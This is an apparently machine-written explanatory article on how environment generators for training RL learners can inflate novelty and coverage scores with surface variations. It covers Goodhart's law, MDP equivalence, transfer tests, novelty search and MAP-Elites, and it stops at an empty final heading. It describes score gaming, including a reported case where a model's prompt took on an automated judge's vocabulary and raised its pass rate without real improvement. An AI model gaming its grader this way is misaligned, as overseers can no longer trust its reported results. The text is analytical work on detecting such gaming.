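# How environment generators game novelty and interestingness scores

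## How environment generators are steered by novelty and interestingness

An environment generator is a program or model that creates simulated worlds, and tasks to carry out in them, to train another AI system. That system, the learner, usually trains by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Because a generator can produce any number of environments, its designers need a rule for choosing which ones to train the learner on. Many use a score for how new, varied or interesting an environment is compared with earlier ones. The score only approximates what the designers care about, and a generator can sometimes raise it by changing names, colours or numbers while the learner's task stays the same. "Gaming" a score means raising it without adding the diversity it stands for. The term doesn't imply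 intent, so it applies even to a blind search procedure.

Environment generators offer an alternative to training in the real world, which is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving system that learns by steering a real car on real roads. Training on live software is also difficult, because systems are hard to reset after a mistake, online services change from week to week, and an exploratory click can have unwanted consequences. Engineers can build simulations by hand, but only a few at a time, and a learner that has mastered a fixed collection has nothing more to learn from it. A generator can keep producing new environments. Google DeepMind (2025) presents its world models, neural networks that simulate how surroundings respond to actions, as a route to an "unlimited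 curriculum of rich simulation environments".

Skills learned in generated environments can transfer to other tasks. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated 341 tasks for agents that operate a personal computer and trained two language models only in synthetic environments. The larger model gained an average of 10.6 points across eight outside benchmarks, and the smaller one gained 8.2.

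### What an environment consists of

In one example from *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a robot has to cross a bridge with moving segments. The *state* is where the robot and every segment are at a given moment. The robot's *actions* are rolling forward, turning and jumping. The *transitions* are the rules that produce the next state from the current state and action, here the physics of the robot and the motion of the segments. The *reward* is a number that grows as the robot gets further across. The *starting state* puts the robot at one end with each segment in its initial position, and a stopping rule ends the attempt if the robot falls. The learner usually receives only a partial view of the state, such as a camera image, called its *observation*.

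An environment defines a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions given what it has observed. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

A generator may control any of these parts. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write the starting state, transition rules and goal of each new game level as executable code. Changing one part can create a new task. If the ball and the moving target stay the same, replacing a reward for hitting the target with a penalty for touching it requires different behaviour. But painting the bridge blue changes only the camera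 image, not how to cross the bridge.

### The loop

The systems differ widely in detail, but most run some version of the same cycle: propose an environment, check that it runs, filter it for learnability, score it against earlier environments, train the learner in it, and store the result.

In recent systems, a language model proposes each new environment, usually with some earlier tasks in its prompt as examples to build on. Older systems mutate the parameters of an existing environment, such as the height of an obstacle.

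Generated code often fails to run, so it needs to be checked. Faldor and colleagues return the error messages to the model for up to five rounds of repair, then drop the task if it still fails. Mitsides and colleagues let the learner take a few steps in each new level and discard any that crash, because they found that repairing them wasn't worthwhile. Code that runs may still pose an impossible task. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by having the generator also write a reference solution and a set of tests, and it uses an environment for training only if the solution passes the tests.

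Generators can filter tasks for learnability, since a learner gains nothing more from a task it always solves or never solves. If p is the learner's success rate, Mitsides and colleagues define learnability as p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time, drops to 0.09 at a success rate of 90%, and reaches zero at either extreme. Wu and colleagues also aim for a pass rate of one half, but they estimate the rate before the new task exists. They measure the pass rate on a seed task and add a fixed guess for how much a given kind of rewrite will change it. Wang and colleagues have various agents make six attempts at a task, three with hints. At least one of the six must succeed, and if all three attempts without hints do, they send the task back to be made harder.

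The success rate is only a stand-in for what a learner could learn. In work by Mitsides and colleagues, learners collected the game's easy early rewards and ignored the level's goal, and these failures looked just like failures on a level that was too hard. The researchers had to add a large bonus for reaching the goal.

Generators can score a proposal against an archive of earlier environments or solutions to check whether it adds anything new. Wang and colleagues use a "diversity gate" that keeps the proposals least similar to tasks already accepted or in progress. They apply it before writing the full task, whereas Faldor and colleagues judge novelty after the code exists. Some systems have no novelty score. Mitsides and colleagues, for example, select levels for learnability and spread their choices over different lines of descent in the archive.

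The learner trains in the environments that pass scoring, and the outcomes are stored in an archive. Faldor and colleagues keep failed tasks as well as solved ones, since both help show the learner's limits. The generator receives examples from the archive in the next round, so the environments that pass scoring also affect what it proposes later.

### Why learnability is not enough

Even a good learnability filter doesn't make the novelty score redundant, because it compares a task with the learner's present ability and not with other tasks. It rejects an exact copy of a mastered task, which has a success rate near 1, but it can accept a near-copy. Suppose a learner can reliably collect one piece of wood in a game. Collecting seven takes longer and leaves more room for error, so the success rate may fall to a half and the task looks worth training on, though the skill is the same. Once the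 learner has mastered seven, the same can happen with eight. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of an agent stuck indefinitely rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations, and Faldor and colleagues give the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. Each variant can be learnable.

Zhang and colleagues choose tasks near the edge of the learner's ability by measuring learning progress, the recent change in success rate. They added a separate test of interestingness because learning progress alone let through endless minor variations.

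A system can measure novelty in three main ways. It can describe each environment or behaviour by a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and measure the distance to the nearest descriptors in the archive. It can run a set of agents in each environment and count the environment as new if the agents perform differently in it, as later versions of the POET system do. Or it can ask a foundation model, a large model trained on broad human-made data, whether the task is new and worthwhile, as OMNI and OMNI-EPIC do.

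There is little evidence on how well any of these measures tracks the variety that matters for training. Li and colleagues found mature methods for checking that a generated environment is correct, but much less work on evaluating its diversity. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often measure diversity from task descriptions or environment code, which may not reflect the abilities a task demands. They trained agents on selections from a pool of 200 environments, with total computation held fixed, and found that performance rose and fell irregularly as the number of environment types increased. Possible reasons include redundancy and conflict between what different environments teach, so the result does not isolate the effect of near-copies.

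Wang and colleagues base their claim that their environments are diverse partly on distances between embeddings, which are descriptors computed by a neural network. The average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.25, against 0.20 for an earlier collection. Their benchmark gains are better evidence that the tasks teach something useful. But their experiments removed only the checks on solvability, difficulty and grading reliability, one at a time, and not the diversity gate, so it is hard to say how much the gate contributed to the gains.

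### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two relevant ways this happens. First, a measure may be imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting the highest scorers also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Second, hard optimisation may lead outside the range in which the correlation held. For example, a distance measure that separates ordinary obstacle courses sensibly could be meaningless for the odd ones a generator produces when it is optimised to maximise distance.

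The amount of damage depends on the errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ the error, and study the average of G among items whose M exceeds a rising threshold. If both parts follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, that average keeps rising. When the goal has twice the error's variance and the two are uncorrelated, about two thirds of a very high score comes from G. They call this case benign, even though M becomes less informative about G among the top scorers. In their second example, extreme errors are fairly common and tend to occur when G is small, so raising the threshold drives the average of G towards its minimum. A novelty score that an easy trick can inflate would resemble the second example, because the proposals with the largest errors would be the trivial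 ones.

When Zhang and colleagues introduced OMNI, they quoted Goodhart's law and applied it to novelty, arguing that an agent might satisfy a novelty measure with many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. They gave this as a reason to replace hand-written formulas with a foundation model, which has absorbed a sense of what is interesting from human writing. Their point about novelty measures rests on earlier work that they cite, and they do not test it in that passage. Their remedy is not automatically exempt from the law, because the model's verdict also becomes a target once it decides which tasks survive. Experiments would have to show whether that verdict is harder to game than a distance measure.

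### Selection and training

A score can steer a generator in two ways. In *selection*, the system discards low-scoring proposals and leaves the generator unchanged. In *training*, the system uses the score as a reward and updates the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring proposals more likely.

A system that draws n proposals and keeps the best can only select from what the generator already produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the known bound on the divergence between the selected outputs and the original ones, which is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 3.6 for 100 proposals and 8.2 for 10,000, so drawing a hundred times as many proposals only slightly more than doubles the bound. A trick that the generator produces once in a million proposals has roughly a one in ten thousand chance of appearing among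 100.

Training has no such ceiling because each update builds on the last, so it exploits a score's errors more heavily. Suppose unusual vocabulary earns a slightly higher novelty score. Proposals with odd words become a little more common, the next batch contains more of them to reward, and after enough updates the generator may produce little else. Weight updates can thus turn behaviour that the generator would almost never have produced into something it does in every proposal.

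Training does not necessarily end up worse than selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the two on written answers, using a large model in place of human judges and smaller models trained to imitate its scores. Under both methods, as the imitation score rose, the large model's score first rose and then fell. At equal imitation scores the two methods looked fairly similar, and training reached a higher peak in the large model's score before the decline. Wahi adds that the methods cannot be ranked only by how far they move the generator from its usual output, because selection can also find errors close to that output.

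The limit on selection also applies to a single draw from an unchanging generator, but the loop seldom works that way. Faldor and colleagues put archived tasks into the prompt for the next proposal, and Mitsides and colleagues derive new levels from stored parents. The weights stay fixed, but each accepted environment changes the distribution from which later ones come, so a trick that passes once can become an example to copy. Such a trick can have a large effect through text alone. Wahi reports a case from a production system in which an automated judge graded another model's explanations. One revision of the model's prompt introduced the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

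## When two environments are the same task

Whether a generator has gamed its score depends on whether its new environments are really new, and judging that requires a standard for when two environments count as the same task. A *surface variation* changes an environment's wording, appearance or constants but not what the learner must learn. A *structural difference* is a change in dynamics, goal or information that calls for a different policy or skill. This distinction is hard to apply because having to learn the same thing could mean that the two environments match mathematically, that the same procedure solves both, or that training in one gives full performance in the other. These definitions usually agree, but not always.

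Three invented environments make them easier to compare:

- Environment A is a warehouse on a grid of ten by ten cells. A robot has to push a red box onto a metal plate. It earns a reward of 1 when the box reaches the plate, and the attempt ends.
- Environment B has the same layout, rules and reward, but the text and graphics show a spaceship, where the robot pushes a blue crate onto a landing pad.
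- Environment C is the warehouse again, described in almost the same words as A, but the plate works only after the robot pulls a lever, which stands behind a wall and out of sight.

A and B are the same task, though they look different. A robot that does exactly what works in A will push the box onto the plate in C and earn no reward, so C is a different task even though it looks like A.

Some generators can produce pairs like A and B on purpose. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits each environment into three layers of code. The base layer holds the states, transitions and rewards. An observation layer determines how much of the state the learner receives, and a "skin" turns those observations into text or images. Changing only the skin turns A into B, whereas C needs a new base layer. A generator built this way could label its own surface variations. A generator that writes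 each environment as a single program, as OMNI-EPIC does, provides no such labels, so someone has to work out afterwards which environments are the same.

### Formal equivalence

An environment described by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, define a *homomorphism* from one MDP to another as a way of translating the first into the second without losing anything that matters for reward. It has two parts. A map f sends each state s of the first MDP to a state f(s) of the second. For each state there is also a map g_s, which sends every action available in s to an action available in f(s). Together they must satisfy two conditions:

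P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″), summed over every s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P and R belong to the first MDP, and P′ and R′ belong to the second. The first condition requires the chance of reaching a state in the second MDP to equal the total chance of reaching any of the states in the first that translate to it. The second condition requires matching actions to earn the same reward. If the maps are also one-to-one, the MDPs are *isomorphic*. *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) uses this term for an exact match.

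A and B are isomorphic. The state map replaces "red box in cell (3, 2)" with "blue crate in cell (3, 2)", and the action maps leave every move unchanged. The definition also covers a mirror image of the warehouse, in which left and right are swapped, because it allows actions to be recoded. It covers a warehouse with a ceiling fan that affects nothing, because several states may translate to one, so f can drop the fan's position. Ravindran and Barto showed that an optimal policy in the second MDP, translated back, is optimal in the first, so a solution to B also gives a solution to A.

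The obvious translation from C to A drops the lever's position from each state, which violates the second condition. Two states of C that differ only in whether the lever is up or down go to the same state of A, but pushing the box onto the plate earns 1 with the lever down and 0 with it up.

*Bisimulation* applies the same idea to individual states. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. As Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out, this is too strict for most uses. If the box slips with probability 10% in one warehouse and 10.1% in another, corresponding states are generally no longer bisimilar. They replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance, and Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State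 Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to states in two different MDPs with the same actions:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W(P₁(·|s, a), P₂(·|s′, a); d) }

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with d at zero everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

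Corresponding states of A and B are at distance zero. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot needs ten moves to get the box onto the plate. Those moves earn 1 in A and nothing in C, so the distance between the starting states of A and C is at least 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If the plate were fifty moves away, discounting would reduce the distance to below 0.012, even though the lever would be just as necessary.

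Tao and colleagues proved that the highest expected returns from two states differ by at most the distance d between them. They also proved that an optimal policy carried over to another environment loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between matched states. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so this second bound adds no information once that largest distance reaches one half.

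Bounds for approximate homomorphisms are loose too. In one of Ravindran and Barto's examples, moving east succeeds 90% of the time and the equivalent move north succeeds 80% of the time. A simplified model uses 85% for both. With γ at 0.9, a reward range of 1 and no error in the rewards, their formula gives an upper bound of 9 on the loss, when the maximum possible loss is 10. The true loss may well be zero, because the best policy depends only on which action ranks highest.

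Computing any of this takes a lot of computer time. The robot and box in A can occupy 9,900 combinations of cells. The running time Ferns and colleagues give for their metric grows with the fourth power of the number of states, or about 10¹⁶ here, before counting actions or rounds of iteration. Exact bisimulation grows with the third power, or about 10¹². Narayanamurthy and Ravindran showed that finding all the symmetries within one MDP is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels. Existing software usually handles that graph problem well, but every state still has to be written out.

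If the transition probabilities are unknown, they have to be estimated too. Tao and colleagues give a formula for how many samples are enough. For 20 states, γ = 0.9, rewards that differ by at most 1, and a 95% chance of an error below 0.1, the formula gives about 600 million samples for every combination of state and action. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer samples would often be enough. But their own experiments used random MDPs with only 20 states, and estimating the transition probabilities of a simulated robot with a camera is far from feasible.

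Even with unlimited computing power, formal equivalence would sometimes give the wrong answer. If A gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, it would fail the reward condition even though the best policy would stay the same. Formal equivalence also does not account for what the learner observes, because an MDP describes only the state of the world. Two copies of C would be the same MDP even if the robot's camera covered the whole building in one and only the neighbouring cells in the other. With the wider view, the robot could head straight for the lever, while with the narrower one it would have to search and remember where it had been. Requiring the observations to match as well, up to a fixed translation, would fix this but make the test even stricter.

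### Equal skill demands

A more practical standard is whether the same procedure solves both environments. In A, the robot goes round to the far side of the box and pushes it towards the plate. This also works in B, with "crate" in place of "box". In C, the robot has to find the lever, pull it and come back before it can use that procedure.

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measure. Their *policy similarity metric* has nearly the same form as the bisimulation distance, but compares the best actions and leaves rewards out:

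d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ W(P^π*(·|x), P^π*(·|y); d*)

Here π* is the optimal policy in each environment, D measures how much its choices differ between states x and y, and W compares what happens next when the learner follows it. Doubling the reward doesn't change the distance. If each state in one environment has a match at distance zero in another, the optimal policy carried over from the second environment is also optimal in the first.

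They tested the measure on a simple game in which a block moves right and has to jump over an obstacle. The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can have 11 heights, which makes 286 versions. Jumping at a fixed distance from the obstacle solves all of them. Reward-based distance measures obscure this shared solution because the expected return from jumping depends on where the obstacle stands.

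The metric requires the optimal policy in both environments, so a generator would have to solve an environment before it could tell whether it was worth solving. Approximate solutions may be enough, though. In the jumping game, the method still worked almost as well when Agarwal and colleagues computed the distances from policies that chose the wrong action up to 40% of the time.

A procedure can also be described at different levels of detail, and no level is neutral. "Try things until the reward arrives" solves A, B and C, while an exact list of moves for A fails if the box starts one cell to the left. Some recent generators compare the programs that solve each task, but this still requires choosing how much detail to compare.

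Even when two tasks have the same solution, one can also be much harder to learn. Psychologists have studied this with disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks between pegs under rules about their sizes. In one version, monsters pass globes to each other, and in another, monsters change the sizes of the globes they hold. The possible positions and moves correspond exactly across versions. Yet in earlier experiments reported by Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, people took up to 16 times as long on the hardest version as on the easiest, the original with disks and pegs.

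Their explanation is that the harder stories make each rule more work to remember and apply. People spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had learned the rules, they finished quickly and at about the same speed in every version, so the disguise's large effect was almost entirely on how long they took to learn the task.

### Transfer

The most direct test is to train a learner in one environment, run it in the other without further training, and compare it with a learner trained there from the start. If the two learners do equally well, training in the second environment gave no advantage over training in the first.

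Two environments count as the same task only if learners transfer in both directions. A robot trained to jump a three-unit gap may clear a two-unit gap, but one trained on the two-unit gap may not clear the wider one. For an archive of 200 environments, a full comparison means training 200 learners and evaluating 39,800 ordered pairs. A generator could check only the nearest few neighbours, but it would need a measure that takes less compute to find them. Because transfer tests take so much compute, they are better suited to occasional audits than to scoring every proposal.

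The result also depends heavily on the learner. Agarwal and colleagues trained agents on 18 versions of the jumping game, spread widely over the possible positions, and tested them on the other 268 using only the screen image. With standard regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training examples, agents solved 17.8% of the test versions. Randomly distorting the training images raised this to 50.7%. Adding a training objective that gave similar internal representations to states calling for similar behaviour raised it to 87.0%. The games were identical throughout, so by the transfer standard, the change in training turned most of them from different tasks into the same task.

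A very capable learner creates the opposite problem. If it can solve C at the first attempt, it will do so after training in A, and the test will wrongly suggest that it learned about the lever in A. Evaluating the learner in C both before and after training in A avoids this, because only the improvement counts.

### Colours, quantities and limits

Faldor and colleagues defend recolouring, although it looks like the clearest surface variation. Their robot learns partly from 64-by-64-pixel camera images, and they argue that an agent trained with one set of colours may do badly in an otherwise identical environment with another. They therefore call colour changes a form of *domain randomization*, the practice of varying irrelevant features during training so that the learner stops relying on them.

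In a control problem that Agarwal and colleagues used, several methods performed optimally in both training environments but failed badly when irrelevant inputs changed. They had relied on features that happened to correlate with the right action.

But this defence shows only that varied colours can be useful training data, not that each colour scheme is a new task. A designer could get the same benefit by randomising the colours at the start of every attempt in a single environment. The defence also fits OMNI-EPIC rather poorly, because Faldor and colleagues train a separate specialist for each task, starting from the policy for a similar one. A series of specialists, each trained on its own colours, may not produce a single policy that ignores colour.

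Colour is sometimes part of a task's structure. Agarwal and colleagues made a version of the jumping game in which the agent must jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. Random image distortion, which had helped before, now hurt performance on unseen red obstacles because it trained the agent to ignore colour, which determined the right action.

Tasks that differ only in quantity are harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues built the deliberately boring tasks for one OMNI experiment from instructions such as "collect N wood", with N from 2 to 10. These tasks are not isomorphic, because a higher N means the state has to track a higher count, but the procedure is the same for every N. Transfer depends on how the learner receives the instruction. In that experiment, the network received a record of which words the instruction contained, so a number absent from training could be an unfamiliar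 input even to an agent that was excellent at collecting wood. A larger N can also add exploration to the task. If only six trees are nearby and each yields one piece of wood, the agent has to search farther away for a seventh piece.

Time limits work similarly. Faldor and colleagues mention limits of three and five minutes among the differences between two object-retrieval tasks, which also take place in different buildings. Suppose the limit were the only difference. If the best route takes two minutes, the robot should behave identically under both limits. If the safe route takes four minutes and a risky shortcut takes two and a half, the three-minute limit requires a different policy. If every route takes four minutes, the three-minute version is impossible, and a learnability filter should reject it.

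If a robot can jump only three units, a generator that widens a gap from three units to four changes one word of the description and one digit of the code, but jumping no longer works. If there is a detour, or a box that the robot can push into the gap, the change has created a new task that calls for a different skill. Widening the gap from two units to three would change the text just as much but barely change the required behaviour. Changing a constant is therefore structural only when the best policy has to change substantially, and is otherwise a surface variation.

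### What depends on the learner

Whether two environments are the same task depends on the learner's body, senses and prior knowledge. The formal description already includes the body, because how far the robot can jump is part of the transitions, but it leaves out the senses and prior knowledge. Eight of the 36 environments in the AutoEnv collection use deliberately misleading words. For example, poison may restore health and water may reduce it. Swapping the two words is formally only a change of labels and would make no difference to a learner that knows no English, but a language model has to learn that the usual meanings don't apply.

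Some judgments hold for every learner. A policy that never pulls the lever earns nothing in C, regardless of which system runs it or how that system was trained, so the difference between A and C is structural. The match between the rules of A and B doesn't depend on the learner either. Any successful policy for one translates into a successful policy for the other, so a learner who has mastered A can at most learn from B to recognise the same situation under a different description.

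That may be worth learning, but once a learner can handle new colours and names in general, more versions of the spaceship add nothing, and a transfer test on that learner would show this. A score that counts B as new may therefore be right for a while, for a learner that is easily confused by appearances, but treating C as a repeat of A would be wrong for any learner.

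## Novelty measured as distance between descriptors

Researchers first used distances between descriptors to score the behaviour of robots in a fixed environment, and later used the same calculation to score generated environments. The original POET system, for example, measured distances between terrain parameters. Comparing two lists of numbers takes almost no time, whereas checking whether two environments are formally equivalent is rarely feasible. But the score misses any difference between environments that doesn't change the numbers in their descriptors.

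### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives a full account of novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008. A search that rewards robots for getting closer to a goal can get stuck in a dead end near the goal, because every way out leads further away at first. To get around this, novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for doing something that earlier robots haven't done.

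Their robot has sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns the readings into movements. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT keeps a population of these networks, copies the best scorers with random changes, and gradually adds neurons and connections. Novelty search supplies the score:

1. Run the robot for a fixed time and record its descriptor x, which in the maze is the position where it stops.
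2. Find the k nearest descriptors, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current population and the archive.
3. Take the average distance to them as the novelty score: ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i from 1 to k.
4. If ρ(x) is above a fixed threshold, add the robot to the archive permanently.
5. Let the robots with the highest scores reproduce.

In the maze, dist is the square of the straight-line distance. A separate check stops the search when a robot finishes within five units of the goal, but this check does not affect the scores.

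On the harder of two mazes, novelty search solved the task in 39 of 40 runs. The same underlying algorithm solved it in 3 of 40 runs when it rewarded closeness to the goal instead of novelty, and in 4 of 40 when it selected robots at random. On the easier maze, novelty search and the closeness reward both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for the closeness reward.

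Novelty search did well here because a robot can stop in only a limited number of places. Once the archive held the spots near the start, a robot could score high only by getting past more walls, so the score rewarded navigation.

Lehman and Stanley also varied the descriptor on the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives a list of 400 numbers, caused no significant loss of performance. Rounding the final position to a four-by-four grid made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Using distance from the goal as the descriptor did more damage, cutting the success rate to 11 runs in 40. With that descriptor, two robots in opposite corners look identical if they are equally far from the goal, so the search can miss a useful new position. Performance therefore depended more on which behaviours the descriptor treated as the same than on its length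 or precision. The 400 numbers were all position coordinates, though, so this result doesn't show that novelty search works with numbers unrelated to the task.

### MAP-Elites and coverage

Novelty search keeps whatever is new, regardless of quality. Quality-diversity search also selects for quality, and its best-known form is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest. For a robot, the performance might be its speed, and the features might be its height and weight. MAP-Elites divides each feature's range into intervals, which produces a grid of cells, and looks for the best solution in each cell.

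The search starts by placing some random solutions in their cells. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a modified copy of the solution in it, and measures the copy's features and performance. If the copy's cell is empty, the search stores the copy there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two solutions performs better. The surviving solutions are called *elites*. A slow robot can be an elite if no faster robot has the same height and weight.

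*Coverage* is the number of cells a search fills divided by the number that could be filled. It doesn't measure how well the solutions perform. In one preliminary experiment, Mouret and Clune searched for neural networks that could recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. MAP-Elites achieved the highest coverage, but random sampling came second, ahead of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and a version of novelty search that also rewarded performance. A method can therefore do well on coverage without searching for good solutions. Mouret and Clune also qualify their claim that the elites are diverse, adding "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space". Faldor and colleagues use a coverage measure in an embedding space to evaluate OMNI-EPIC.

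### How a duplicate can beat a new task

The three warehouse environments, given invented coordinates, can show how these scores go wrong. Suppose a generator uses a two-number embedding of each environment's text as the descriptor, with k = 3. In the archive, environment A, where a robot pushes a box onto a plate, is at (0, 0), and two other warehouse tasks are at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The generator now proposes B and C. B is A reworded as a spaceship, and its different vocabulary puts it at (3, 0). C requires the robot to find a hidden lever first, but its text is so close to A's that it lands at (1, 1). Using ordinary distance, their novelty scores are:

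ρ(B) = (3 + 2 + √10) / 3 ≈ 2.72

ρ(C) = (√2 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.14

The duplicate, B, scores much higher than C, and an archive with a threshold of 2 would admit B and reject C. The generator can then repeat the trick with a farmyard version of A at (0, 3), which would also score 2.72, even with B in the archive. An exact copy of B would score (0 + 2 + 3) / 3, or about 1.67, which is still higher than C's score because the zero is averaged with two larger distances. With k = 1, the exact copy would score zero, but B would still have beaten C by 2 to 1.

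The fault lies in the descriptor, which responds more to vocabulary than to rules, while the formula works as intended. If the descriptor were the length of the shortest solution, A and B would have the same value and C would have a different one. Researchers have to test whether a particular embedding makes this mistake, since it depends on the network and on how the generator writes its descriptions.

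Coverage can be inflated in the same way. If the plane is divided into 16 square cells centred on the whole-number coordinates from 0 to 3, and all of them can be filled, the archive fills three cells and has a coverage of about 19%. Adding either B or C raises coverage to 25%, so the duplicate counts as much as the new task. Adding three copies of A to the original archive, each disguised differently, at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), raises coverage to 37.5% without adding a new task.

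A grid can also lose a new task. If C's text were slightly closer to A's, the two would share a cell, and MAP-Elites would keep only the one with the higher performance score. If that score is the learner's success rate, MAP-Elites would probably keep A, because C is harder.

### Useless regions and noisy measurements

A novelty score can also fail when the descriptor is accurate but most of the space it describes is useless. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, letting robots drive into an endless empty plain. A robot could then reach a new position by leaving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100, so the result doesn't support returning to the goal-based score.

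One response is to count novelty only for items that meet a minimum standard. Lehman and Stanley (2010) proposed this method, *minimal criteria novelty search*, in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. They compared it to natural evolution, where organisms can live in any way that lets them survive and reproduce. In two maze experiments, the method found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search for the goal. For the maze with missing walls, a suitable criterion might be that the robot must finish inside the maze.

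Environment generators apply the same idea through solvability checks and learnability filters, which keep out broken and impossible environments that can look very novel. Neither catches renaming, because B is solvable whenever A is. If the new vocabulary confuses the learner for a while, B may even pass a learnability filter that would reject A as already mastered.

Noise can also fill cells. If chance affects a robot's path, the same controller may finish in a different cell each time, and a search that runs every copy once may store several copies as different behaviours. Running each item several times and averaging its descriptor reduces the problem, but computing time rises in proportion to the number of runs. Averaging can't correct a consistent error, so it doesn't help with the spaceship text, which has the same embedding every time.

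### Descriptors learned from data

A hand-chosen descriptor can leave out something important. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) gives the example of an object whose final position is the descriptor. The search then rewards different final positions but not different paths to the same position. Choosing a good descriptor also takes prior knowledge of the task, which a designer may not have.

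Their system, AURORA, learns the descriptor from sensory data such as camera images. It uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Those numbers become the descriptor. AURORA alternates between searching for new behaviours with the current descriptor and retraining the autoencoder on everything in the archive. After each retraining, it recalculates all the descriptors because the old ones no longer fit the new network.

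AURORA covered nearly as much of the hand-made descriptor space as a version that used that descriptor. It also found variety that the hand-made descriptor had missed. In a simulated air-hockey task, it found more varied paths for the puck to the same final positions, and in some runs a six-legged robot learned to roll onto its back. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that AURORA, with its learned descriptors, performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with a predefined descriptor.

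Learned descriptors can also miss or distort differences between behaviors. When Grillotti and Cully limited the descriptor to two numbers, AURORA found a narrower range of body orientations, because two numbers leave out some of the information in the pictures. In the maze, the two-number descriptor placed some robots far apart although they had finished very close together. It made this error, the same as placing B far from A, even though the sensory data contained the robots' positions. When Grillotti and Cully retrained the autoencoder from scratch on the same archive, the distances made more sense, which suggests that the error came from training it gradually as the search explored unevenly.

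A learned descriptor may also get worse because of what the search collects. One variant of AURORA was more likely to build on behaviours that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, on the theory that these were surprising. It explored quickly at first, but on the six-legged robot its coverage fell significantly after 5,000 rounds. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the archive filled up with outliers and that training on them made the autoencoder worse, but they did not test this explanation separately.

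AURORA also does not distinguish useful variety from useless variety. In *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, Grillotti and Cully (2022) therefore added a practical task, such as navigating to random targets. A buffer stores the behaviours that helped to solve the task. Their method multiplies an item's distances by its relevance, which is 1 divided by its average distance to the nearest behaviours in the buffer, so new items close to useful ones enter the archive more easily. In tests on the six-legged robot, the resulting collections were diverse and well suited to the task.

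This correction uses the same descriptor as the original score, so it can have the same errors. Suppose the buffer in the warehouse example contains only A. B is 3 units from A, so its score falls from 2.72 to about 0.91. C is √2 units from A, so its score falls from 1.14 to about 0.80. The gap is much smaller, but B, the duplicate, still scores higher than C.

### Images that fooled a classifier

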